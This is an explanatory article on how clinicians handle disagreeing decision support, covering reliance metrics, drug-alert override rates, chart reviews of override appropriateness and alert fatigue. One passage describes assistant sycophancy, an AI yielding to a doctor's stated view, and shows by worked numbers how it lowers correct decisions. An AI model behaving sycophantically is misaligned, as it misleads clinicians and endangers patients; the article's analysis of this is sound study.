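# How clinicians respond to decision support that disagrees with them, and what this rewards in clinical AI

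## What counts as disagreement, and when rejecting advice is a mistake

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific warnings, risk estimates, diagnoses or recommendations. The simplest systems check a new prescription against stored rules. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients*, a review of alert systems, describes more complex ones that draw on the patient's electronic health record. Language models, which are trained on large bodies of text and answer in prose, are a recent addition.

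With all of these tools, the clinician still decides. Either the clinician or the software can be wrong, so much of the software's value depends on what happens when they disagree. The companies behind the software can also see what doctors accept, rate highly and buy. The two questions here are what clinicians do with advice that contradicts them, and what their behaviour rewards in the products built for them.

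### Three cases

A doctor orders ibuprofen, a common painkiller, for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin. Together the two drugs raise the risk of bleeding, so the software interrupts the order with an alert, which is a warning or reminder that it shows without being asked. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert by going ahead anyway. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends reserving interruptions that require a response for severe dangers, and showing lesser warnings less intrusively, for example on demand.

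An alert of this kind warns against one act and may not contradict anything the doctor believes. She may know the bleeding risk and have decided that a few days of the painkiller, with monitoring, are worth it. Whether her override was a mistake depends on the patient, so someone has to examine the record to find out. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) did this for medication alerts in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, assessing the alert and the physician's response separately. An override is appropriate if reviewers of the record judge it clinically justified, and a high override rate proves little until someone has made that judgment.

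A clinician and a tool can also disagree by degree. For example, a family doctor sees a patient with rectal bleeding and thinks that about 20 in 100 such patients have bowel cancer, while a risk calculator's estimate is 4 in 100. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, studied this situation with 157 general practitioners in England and 20 written cases. For each case, the doctors entered their own risk estimate and how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw the score from QCancer, an established calculator that the researchers did not name to them, and could revise both answers.

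How much a gap between two risk estimates matters depends on the threshold for action. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, uses a cancer risk of 3% as its threshold for referral. Estimates of 20% and 4% would therefore both lead to a referral, while estimates of 5% and 2% would lead to opposite decisions despite being closer together. In the study, doctors' inclination to refer changed in 26% of responses after they saw the score, but the decision reversed completely in only 3%.

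Kostopoulou and her colleagues counted a decision as appropriate if it matched the 3% threshold applied to QCancer's own score, so the score could never be wrong by this measure. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), a second analysis of the same doctors, explains that the written cases gave only clinical facts that QCancer uses, which makes the measure reasonable within the experiment. In a real consultation, the doctor also sees the patient and may have good reason to disagree with the score.

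In the remaining case, a doctor settles on a diagnosis, then asks a language-model assistant for a second opinion, and it gives a different one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Their assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then read CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own. One question was which of two forms of rosacea, a chronic facial skin condition, the patient had.

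When a doctor and a chat assistant give different answers, at most one can be right, and the assistant supports its answer with prose and citations. The doctor may well begin by telling the assistant what she thinks, which may change its answer. The other tools don't take her opinion as an input. QCancer uses risk factors and symptoms, and a drug alert uses the order and the record.

### Four outcomes and two rates

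Suppose a clinician has committed to an initial judgment, the advice differs from it, and exactly one of the two is right. There are then four possible outcomes.

| Initial judgment | Advice | What the clinician does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Good switch |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the initial judgment | Wrongly kept answer |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the initial judgment | Rightly kept answer |
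| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Harmful switch |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced the scheme in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* and tried it with 200 online participants sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) applied it to diagnosis. They asked 46 lay people to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with a tool's diagnosis on the screen. If a participant chooses influenza and then sees "dengue", keeping her answer is a wrongly kept answer when the patient has dengue, and changing it is a harmful switch when the patient has influenza, but she sees the same screen in both cases.

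Two rates summarise many such cases:

- **Correct-advice adoption rate** = good switches ÷ (good switches + wrongly kept answers)
- **Wrong-advice resistance rate** = rightly kept answers ÷ (rightly kept answers + harmful switches)

Researchers call them relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Ideally both would be 100%, but Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical limit, since nobody can always tell good advice from bad.

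Suppose a discerning doctor disagrees with the advice in 100 cases. Exactly one of them is right each time, the advice in 60 cases and the doctor in 40. She switches to the correct advice in 42 of the 60, so her correct-advice adoption rate is 70%. She keeps her right answer in 32 of the 40, so her wrong-advice resistance rate is 80%. The table compares her results with those of three cruder ways of handling the same cases.

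| | Correct-advice adoption rate | Wrong-advice resistance rate | Advice accepted | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning doctor | 70% | 80% | 50 | 74 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 40 |

Either rate can look excellent by itself for a bad reason, as the last two rows show. Something similar happened with the lay participants. Von Felten and colleagues gave them one tool trained on balanced data and another trained on far too many dengue cases, and arranged for each to be right in half of the cases shown. Participants kept 75% of their right answers when the skewed tool disagreed, compared with 58% for the balanced one. The higher rate is not evidence of better judgment, because participants had largely stopped listening to the skewed tool and took its correct advice only 12% of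 the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool.

Average final accuracy can also improve while doctors abandon correct answers more often. Suppose a redesign of the software makes the discerning doctor more trusting, so that she makes 54 good switches and keeps 24 of her right answers. Her correct final answers rise from 74 to 78, but her harmful switches double from 8 to 16. Chanda and colleagues measure the two rates separately for this reason.

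The method requires clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Kostopoulou and colleagues concede that their doctors might have relied on the score more if they had not first had to state an estimate, which then served as an anchor. Outside experiments, doctors seldom record such an answer. An order that sets off an alert partly records one, but a doctor who opens an assistant with an open question leaves no initial judgment to compare. Most of the evidence also comes from people who are not doctors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of the subject across many fields, and 20 had recruited novices.

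### What acceptance and agreement leave out

The discerning doctor accepts the advice in 50 of 100 cases, the same number as the coin toss, but makes 24 more correct decisions. The acceptance rate doesn't show this difference because it counts good and harmful switches alike. But acceptance is far easier to count than correctness. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, a study of 96 alerts for preventive care and chronic disease, scored clinicians as responsive if an alert led to an action such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, and as unresponsive if they only acknowledged, deferred or dismissed it. This is a reasonable measure of engagement, but it gives a clinician who rightly dismisses an irrelevant reminder the same score as one who ignores a vital one.

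Measures of overall agreement are weaker still. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) distinguishes the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the system's advice, from the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the system's answer. If the 100 invented disagreements were among 900 other cases in which doctor and software agreed throughout, the discerning doctor and the coin toss would both have an agreement fraction of 95%, and the doctor who rejects every contradiction would have one of 90%.

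Those 900 cases can't be used to measure reliance. If a doctor suspects influenza, the software also suggests it and she records it, nobody can tell whether the software influenced her. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out for that reason. They also leave out the occasional case in which the clinician's final answer is one that neither she nor the software first proposed. These exclusions can remove most of the data. In the counts that Chanda and colleagues published, only 219 of 736 decisions paired a right answer with a wrong one. The same counts imply that in six decisions physicians gave up a correct answer that CORA had also given, which is hard to call reliance.

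Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used an older scheme, under which a person who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong has relied too much on the machine. Schemmer and colleagues object that such a person might have been wrong without any advice, and that it matters ethically whether the software led a competent doctor to abandon a right answer or only failed to correct a mistaken one. Their objection seems sound as far as reliance goes, but agreement can still do harm by making a doctor more confident in a wrong answer, even if the answer doesn't change. Pálfi and colleagues had doctors give a range around each risk estimate, and found that doctors became more confident the closer the score was to their own estimate.

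### Discounting, automation bias and sycophancy

A choice can be judged "wrongly kept" or "harmful" only once the truth is known, and the clinician has to make it before then. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish errors that follow a pattern, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which they cannot. If all of a system's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the clinician or the system, whichever is right more often. In the invented set, a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad should therefore accept all of it. She would get 60 cases right and make 40 harmful switches without reasoning badly in any of them.

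For this reason, a single bad outcome does not show bias. Reliance is misplaced when a person gives advice more or less weight than it deserves.

**Advice discounting** is giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Where the advice is a number, psychologists calculate a weight of advice:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) ÷ (initial estimate − advice)

A doctor who starts at 20%, sees a score of 4% and settles on 16% has moved 4 points out of a possible 16, so she has given the score a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it. According to Pálfi and colleagues, researchers usually read anything below 0.5 as discounting, because averaging gives the best results when judge and adviser come from the same population. That benchmark suits a colleague's opinion better than a calculator's score. A doctor should give more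 than half the weight to a score that is much more accurate than she is, and less than half to one that leaves out a decisive finding.

**Automation bias** is the opposite fault, giving a computer's advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. Raees and Papangelis link it to complacency and a belief that the system is superior. Chanda and colleagues expect it to appear as a high correct-advice adoption rate and a wrong-advice resistance rate near zero, which is the "accepts everything" row of the table. This pattern suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it, because a doctor who could not judge the advice would produce it too.

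**Sycophancy** is a fault in the assistant, a tendency to side with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. It can leave both reliance rates unchanged. Suppose the discerning doctor now tells the assistant her opinion first, and it gives way in half of the 100 cases, equally often when she is right and when she is wrong. She handles the remaining 50 disagreements as well as before, so her rates are still 70% and 80%. But in 30 cases the assistant has endorsed her mistake instead of correcting it, and she would have switched to the right answer in 21 of them. In the other 20 it has dropped a mistaken objection, which would have led her to switch wrongly in only 4. Her final decisions now match the assistant's answer in 75 cases instead of 50, but the number she gets right falls from 74 to 57.

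## How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Prescribing software logs the alerts it shows and what the prescriber does next, so researchers can count overrides in the millions. Much of this research concerns drug interactions, in which one drug alters the effect of another or adds to its dangers. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Their paper is a preprint, and the website of the journal they submitted it to still marked it as unreviewed in March 2026.

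The estimate is an average across studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.0% to 86.7%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so a hospital could not use the average to predict its own rate. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues found a similar range, 55% to 98%, across 34 studies in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The oldest study, from 2002, covered 108 alerts at two sites in Washington State, where clinicians overrode 88% of them. The largest, *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and Aaron, 2019), covered 3.1 million alerts at ten American sites, where clinicians overrode 91%.

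Override rates aren't reliably lower when only serious drug interactions are counted. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020) studied only high-priority alerts, and Villa Zapata and colleagues list the study's override rate as 96%.

### What counts as an override

Part of the spread comes from how researchers count overrides. In the Korean emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, the log recorded an alert as accepted if the doctor dropped the order. The researchers then read the patients' records and found that many doctors had placed the same order again soon afterwards, so they counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Of the 382 alerts in their sample, 200 had been logged as overridden and 182 as accepted. The new definition raised the number of overrides to 355, so at least 155 of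 the 182 alerts logged as accepted were reclassified as overrides.

An earlier study at the same hospital used only the log and reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in the later study. The re-orders don't explain the whole gap, because the hospital changed its supplier of drug rules between the studies and the later sample was weighted towards alerts that doctors often override.

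Repeated alerts also complicate the count. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, doctors must contact a pharmacist for a password to prescribe two drugs together when the official labels warn against it. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) reports 1,449 of these alerts in one year's log. Some appeared because doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning, found they had cancelled the prescription, and started again. Merging repeats from the same day left 531 alerts, and merging repeats across a patient's visits left 170. Doctors overrode 111 of those 170 (65.3%).

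The largest count from Saudi Arabia includes repeated alerts. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, report that two hospitals in Riyadh generated 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years and that clinicians overrode 95.2% of them. On the wards there were 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Four-fifths of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug, and a doctor could set off several of these by combining warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose.

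Papers on the same set of alerts can report different override rates. Villa Zapata and colleagues list rates of 60% and 55% from two papers on what are evidently the same 24,849 alerts from Massachusetts clinics, and don't explain the difference. Direct observation avoids some of these problems, though on a small scale. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three heart wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

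### Overrides by type of alert

Override rates also vary with the subject of the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts of every kind and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For alerts about a patient's age alone, the rates ranged from about 2% to 87%.

In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2014) analysed 157,483 alerts from about two million drug orders and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. They examined the records behind 600 of the overrides and judged an average of 53% appropriate. The table compares six of the alert types from this study, using the figures that Poly and colleagues give.

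| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute from the list of preferred drugs | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Prescribers overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts about equally often, but the reviewers approved of nearly all the allergy overrides and few of the kidney ones. If the reviewed cases were typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 6% of allergy alerts and 69% of kidney alerts.

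Other research supports the result for allergies. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of inpatient warnings and 77% of outpatient warnings, and reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate. One reason is that allergy lists are imprecise. Poly and colleagues reviewed a study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where 99 overridden allergy alerts concerned paracetamol. In 89 of them, the patient's recorded reaction was to a product that combined paracetamol with something else, such as the opioid oxycodone, so the paracetamol may not have caused it.

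Kidney alerts warn that a patient's kidneys may be too weak for a drug or its usual dose. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such alerts. Of the 289 overrides they reviewed, only 29.4% were appropriate. In most of the appropriate overrides, the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily or was close to the cut-off. Prescribers most often justified an override by saying that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the reviewers accepted this reason in about a third of cases.

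The table's 12% for interactions is less reliable. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), whose team overlapped with Nanji's, judged 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate in alerts from the same three years. Either the samples or the reviewers' standards were very different.

### How reviewers judge an override

Slight and colleagues studied alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The health system had already removed some of its drug interaction rules to reduce false alarms, and prescribers accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and randomly selected eight overrides from each, for a total of 496.

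A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug pairs. They classed an override as inappropriate if the combination raised the risk of, for example, a dangerous heart rhythm, a sharp fall in blood pressure, or serotonin syndrome (a toxic reaction to some antidepressants and painkillers). That left 338 appropriate overrides (68.2%). A pharmacist then read the patients' records to check whether prescribers had done what they said they would do when they overrode the alert. For example, a prescriber who chose "will monitor as recommended" for a patient on warfarin had to have ordered a clotting test within three weeks.

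Prescribers promised monitoring in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the record showed it in only 43. Across all 338 appropriate overrides, the prescriber had carried out the intended action or had good grounds for the stated reason in 214. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the share of appropriate overrides from 68.2% to 43%.

It is unclear how much selecting heavy overriders lowered these figures. Cho and colleagues compared the 25 prescribers who most often overrode kidney alerts with ten others. The first group overrode 95.0% of their alerts and the second 78.9%, but similar shares of those overrides were appropriate (28.4% and 31.6%), so frequent overriding was a poor indicator of bad judgment in this small comparison.

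Cho and her colleagues also used a different procedure. For each override, they reviewed six months of kidney readings, searched the record for anything that supported the prescriber's stated reason, and checked whether the prescriber had first tried a substitute or a minimal dose. Reviewers who follow such criteria usually agree with each other. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that reviewers can apply a set of criteria consistently, but a different set might still produce a very different result, as the Harvard figures show. Reviewers in the Korean study agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded well, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

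Reviewers also have to judge the alert separately from the clinician's response, because both can be right. Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed 307 overridden alerts. The software had followed its own rules in showing 80% of them, and 79% of the overrides made sense for the patient. Often both were true of the same case. All 40 of the egg-allergy alerts they reviewed were correct under the rules, but the doctor was justified in overriding 38 of them, mostly to give vaccines or intravenous feeding.

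The researchers reviewed about as many alerts of rare types as of common ones, so the 79% isn't quite the rate for the hospitals as a whole. Weighting each type by how often clinicians overrode it puts the share of appropriate overrides at roughly 87%. That would still mean more than half a million inappropriate overrides among the 4.2 million, though the estimate depends heavily on 37 duplicate-drug alerts.

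### What irrelevant alerts do to the figures

In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Differences in skill or care between clinicians could hardly explain this whole range. The share also depends on how many of the alerts are relevant, even when clinicians are equally careful. For example, suppose a clinician heeds nine out of ten relevant alerts and overrides every irrelevant one. If 10 of every 100 alerts are relevant, she overrides 91 and is wrong once, so about 1% of her overrides are inappropriate. If 90 of every 100 are relevant, she overrides 19 and is wrong nine times, or 47%.

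Overrides in a Boston hospital's intensive care units were more often appropriate after the hospital replaced its own record system with a commercial one. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato, Seger and colleagues, 2017) reported that clinicians using the old system overrode 74% of kidney alerts, and that 27% of those overrides were appropriate. With the new system they overrode 97%, and 87.5% of the reviewed overrides were appropriate. This share rose because more of the alerts were unnecessary. The new system warned about potassium and magnesium supplements, which the old one had not, and the researchers considered these warnings clinically insignificant.

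In the Korean study, Park and colleagues reviewed accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, which makes it possible to calculate the ideal override rate. They judged 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who responded perfectly would therefore have accepted those 28 and overridden the other 354, an override rate of 92.7%.

| | Relevant alerts heeded (of 28) | Override rate | Appropriate responses (of 382) |
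|---|---|---|---|
| Actual doctors | 13 | 92.9% | 353 |
| Perfect doctor | 28 | 92.7% | 382 |
| Doctor who overrides everything | 0 | 100% | 354 |

The actual override rate is almost exactly the ideal one, but the doctors missed 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. This failure isn't visible in the last column either, because a doctor who ignored every alert would have made one more appropriate response than the real doctors did. Accepting an alert wasn't always right either. Of the 27 alerts that led doctors to permanently drop or change an order, the reviewers thought 13 warranted the change and eight did not, and they couldn't decide about the other six.

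Park and colleagues drew their sample from 20 medication alerts that doctors frequently overrode, because they expected those to be the least relevant. They also left out drug-interaction alerts and alerts that were hard to assess, so their results don't describe alerts in general. They counted an alert as relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and had helped the doctor with the prescription. The Saudi reviewers, who checked only whether the software had followed its rules, passed 80% of alerts.

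The best measure of a clinician's attention is the share of relevant alerts that she heeds, which here is 13 of 28, or 46%. We can't calculate this share from most reviews of appropriateness, because they include only overridden alerts, with no count of the relevant alerts that clinicians accepted.

### Harm after an override

Many inappropriate overrides don't harm the patient, and few researchers have checked how often they do. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues assessed clinical outcomes, and only five of the 23 in the review by Poly and colleagues looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medicine. In all five studies that looked for these events, inappropriate overrides were associated with more of them. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones.

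The intensive-care study from Boston, carried out under the commercial system, is the most informative. Researchers reviewed 2,448 overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. In the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug, reviewers who didn't know how their colleagues had rated the override searched the records for adverse events. They found 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the severity of organ failure, but patients whose doctors overrode alerts inappropriately may have differed in other ways.

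The result depends heavily on what counts as an injury. In 52 of the 56 events, the drug was only a possible cause. Thirty-six of the events were a lengthened QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that makes dangerous rhythms more likely but that the patient may never notice. One patient, who already had a long QT interval on admission, had a cardiac arrest after a doctor added a drug despite the alert, and died some days later. The reviewers thought the override might have contributed.

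The same figures imply that about three-quarters of the 56 events followed overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate. The overall rate, 56 events in 1,636 cases or 3.4 per 100, is close to the lower of the two rates because appropriate overrides were far more numerous. Patients can still come to harm when a clinician is right to accept a risk.

Other counts of harm are lower. Wong and colleagues found seven adverse drug events in their study of the older Boston system, which covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts, and these too were more likely after mistaken overrides. Nasuhara and colleagues found no incidents in the Japanese patients' records up to 28 months after the 111 password overrides. This is only partly reassuring, because even if 1% of such overrides led to an incident, there would be about a one-in-three chance of finding none in 111 cases. These doctors also had to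 obtain a password to override the warning, so they knew about it. The result can't be generalized to alerts that clinicians dismiss unread because of alert fatigue.

### What a log cannot record

Logs show clearly where overrides concentrate. In the study by Cho and colleagues, 40 of the 584 prescribers who triggered kidney alerts accounted for almost half of those alerts, and in the Harvard sample eight drugs accounted for about three-quarters of the overrides. A hospital can act on these patterns without knowing why clinicians overrode the alerts.

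Many systems ask clinicians for a reason when they override an alert, but the answers explain little. Wright and colleagues found 177 different override reasons in use at their ten sites. In Riyadh, the most common menu choice was "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place, and the next was "no overridden reason selected". Doctors there typed an explanation for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless, such as a single letter or "CCCC". In Japan, nearly every doctor chose "others". The most frequent reason in the Harvard study was "will monitor as recommended", but the records often did not confirm that this monitoring took place.

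No log records what the clinician believed before the alert appeared. Nasuhara and colleagues cite a study of interaction alerts in which physicians overrode 91.5%. The physicians already knew of 82.0% of the interactions and were unaware of 15.9%. A doctor who overrides an alert may have already known of the interaction and planned for it, and so had no opinion to revise. The doctor may also have been unaware of it, read the alert and decided that it was wrong, or dismissed the alert unread. The log entry is the same in all three cases. The correct-advice adoption rate applies only when the clinician was wrong and the advice was right, but a chart review can establish only whether the order was a mistake, not whether the doctor held a mistaken belief or whether the alert changed it.

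## Why clinicians stop responding to alerts, and what restores attention

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who receive many alerts, or irrelevant ones, pay less attention to alerts, even useful ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that the term covers two mechanisms. One is overload, in which a clinician receives more information than she has the time or concentration to sort through. The other is desensitization, in which an alert works best when it is new and loses its effect as she gets used to it.

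Overload and desensitization call for different remedies. A hospital can relieve overload by cutting useless alerts or reducing clinicians' workload. Retiring old alerts, or changing how they look so that clinicians notice them again, would work better against desensitization.

### Testing the two mechanisms

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians, all in family practice, received 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Because acceptance of drug alerts could hardly fall further, the clearest results concern reminders.

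| Mechanism | Prediction | Result for reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Clinicians with more patients or visits accept fewer | No association |
| Overload | Clinicians with sicker patients accept fewer | Weak once adjusted for other factors |
| Overload | Clinicians who get more reminders per visit accept fewer | 30% lower acceptance for each extra reminder |
| Overload | Clinicians who get more repeated reminders accept fewer | 10% lower for each 5-point rise in the share of repeats |
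| Desensitization | Acceptance of a new reminder starts high, then falls | Seen in one of six new reminders |

The 30% fall is relative, so a clinician who accepts 20 of every 100 reminders would be expected to accept 14 if she received one more per visit, and about 10 if she received two more. But this compares clinicians who also differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that the extra reminders caused the fall. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which goes against the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients explains this result.

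The finding that workload made no difference is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured workload by the number of visits in a year. That number doesn't show how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared, and they had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a measure of overload because a repeat seldom contains anything new. They could equally have treated repeats as a measure of desensitization, since a clinician who keeps seeing the same useless alert may learn to ignore it.

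Repeated alerts can also lower the acceptance rate without any fatigue. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeats when they had overridden the drug alert the first time, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted it. A doctor who decided in January that a patient tolerates two drugs together has little reason to decide differently in March. Each repeat adds an override to the log, even though she is paying as much attention as before.

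Only six new reminders ran long enough and reached enough clinicians to test for desensitization. Response peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

Other studies do show responses to alerts declining over time. Ancker and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors received alerts to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul for the first 18 months of a new record system. Its alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription, and doctors could carry on without responding. Override rates began to climb after a year, and the average doctor's rate was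 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

The increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which fits either mechanism. The timing fits desensitization poorly, because an alert that loses its novelty should start to lose its effect well before a year. Cha and colleagues also report that alerts became more frequent around the same time, and they didn't check whether the overrides were appropriate. The extra overrides may have been correct responses to additional irrelevant alerts.

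### How to tell whether clinicians are fatigued

Changes in override rates are a poor guide to attention. For example, Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. At the old rate, they accepted 7 of every 100 alerts. If the hospital had removed 50 of the 93 they overrode, they would have accepted the same 7 out of the remaining 50, for an override rate of 86%.

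A study of warfarin interaction alerts, which Ancker and colleagues also cite, is better evidence for overload because expert reviewers read the charts. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts the clinician received at the same time.

Few researchers have defined alert fatigue precisely enough to measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to physicians for criteria that would establish whether fatigue was present. Only one review had any, and it used the number of alerts, which measures the supposed cause of fatigue, not fatigue itself. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

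Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue would lead clinicians to override all types of alert at similar rates, so most of their mistakes would fall on whichever type was most often relevant. If clinicians dismiss some types much more than others, they may be misjudging the risk, or the alerts may be badly designed. Ray and colleagues cite the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, in which overrides of interaction alerts were among the least appropriate, but at least one other type was overridden more often.

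If clinicians underestimate the severity of an interaction, stating it more clearly should help more than narrowing the rule so that the alert appears less often. A narrower rule might also miss a patient who needed the warning.

The example only partly supports the argument. Slight and colleagues judged interaction overrides much more favourably, so Nanji's prescribers may not have misjudged these alerts so badly. The prescribers did override allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, even though the two types differ greatly in value, which is what Ray and colleagues would expect from fatigue. But they overrode far fewer duplicate-drug alerts, so they were still selective about some types.

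Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a substantial and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after adjusting for other influences. They describe this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. This measure has the advantage of not counting a justified override as a symptom of fatigue.

The rate of appropriate responses would also be a poor measure of inattention wherever most alerts are irrelevant. In Park's Korean sample, for example, the rate wouldn't have fallen even if clinicians had stopped paying attention entirely. Counting only responses to relevant alerts would work better. Hospitals would also need a baseline from before fatigue set in, which may be impossible to get where clinicians have used the same system for years.

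### What clinicians say about alerts

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Some didn't notice alerts at all, and one called them "just part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it half-read. Many of these doctors considered this efficient and didn't feel fatigued by it. The doctors who found alerts tiring were often those who tried to interpret them, and some eventually gave up and clicked through. Quick dismissals are therefore an unreliable sign of fatigue, although a half-read alert can still lead to a mistake.

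The junior doctors complained of repeated alerts, irrelevant alerts and several alerts at once, up to ten in a single encounter by one account. They rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. This agrees with Ancker and colleagues' findings. Unlike the New York records, the interviews also point to time pressure, especially on ward rounds and after-hours shifts.

Some of the doctors described desensitization too. Making an error could lead them to read alerts properly for a while, but the old habit tended to return. One doctor thought bright colours would stop working once a doctor had seen the same alert 20 times in a day. New doctors also learned from watching colleagues click through alerts, so some may have picked up the habit before they had seen many bad alerts themselves.

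For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 15 inpatient clinicians in Boston, most of them doctors in training, and seven people who manage or build the alerts. The clinicians said they had lost trust in alerts because of false alarms and now overrode most of them, appropriate or not. They singled out sepsis alerts, which warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection, as seldom accurate or informative. But they said they would still tolerate false alarms for a danger this serious, and would accept an alert that stopped their work if the risk was high enough.

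The people who ran the system worried more about missing a case. They told Khan and Schnipper that the hospital's administration considered an alert successful if it fired as designed, whatever clinicians did next. Hundreds of invited clinicians never replied, so those who took part may have had unusually strong opinions.

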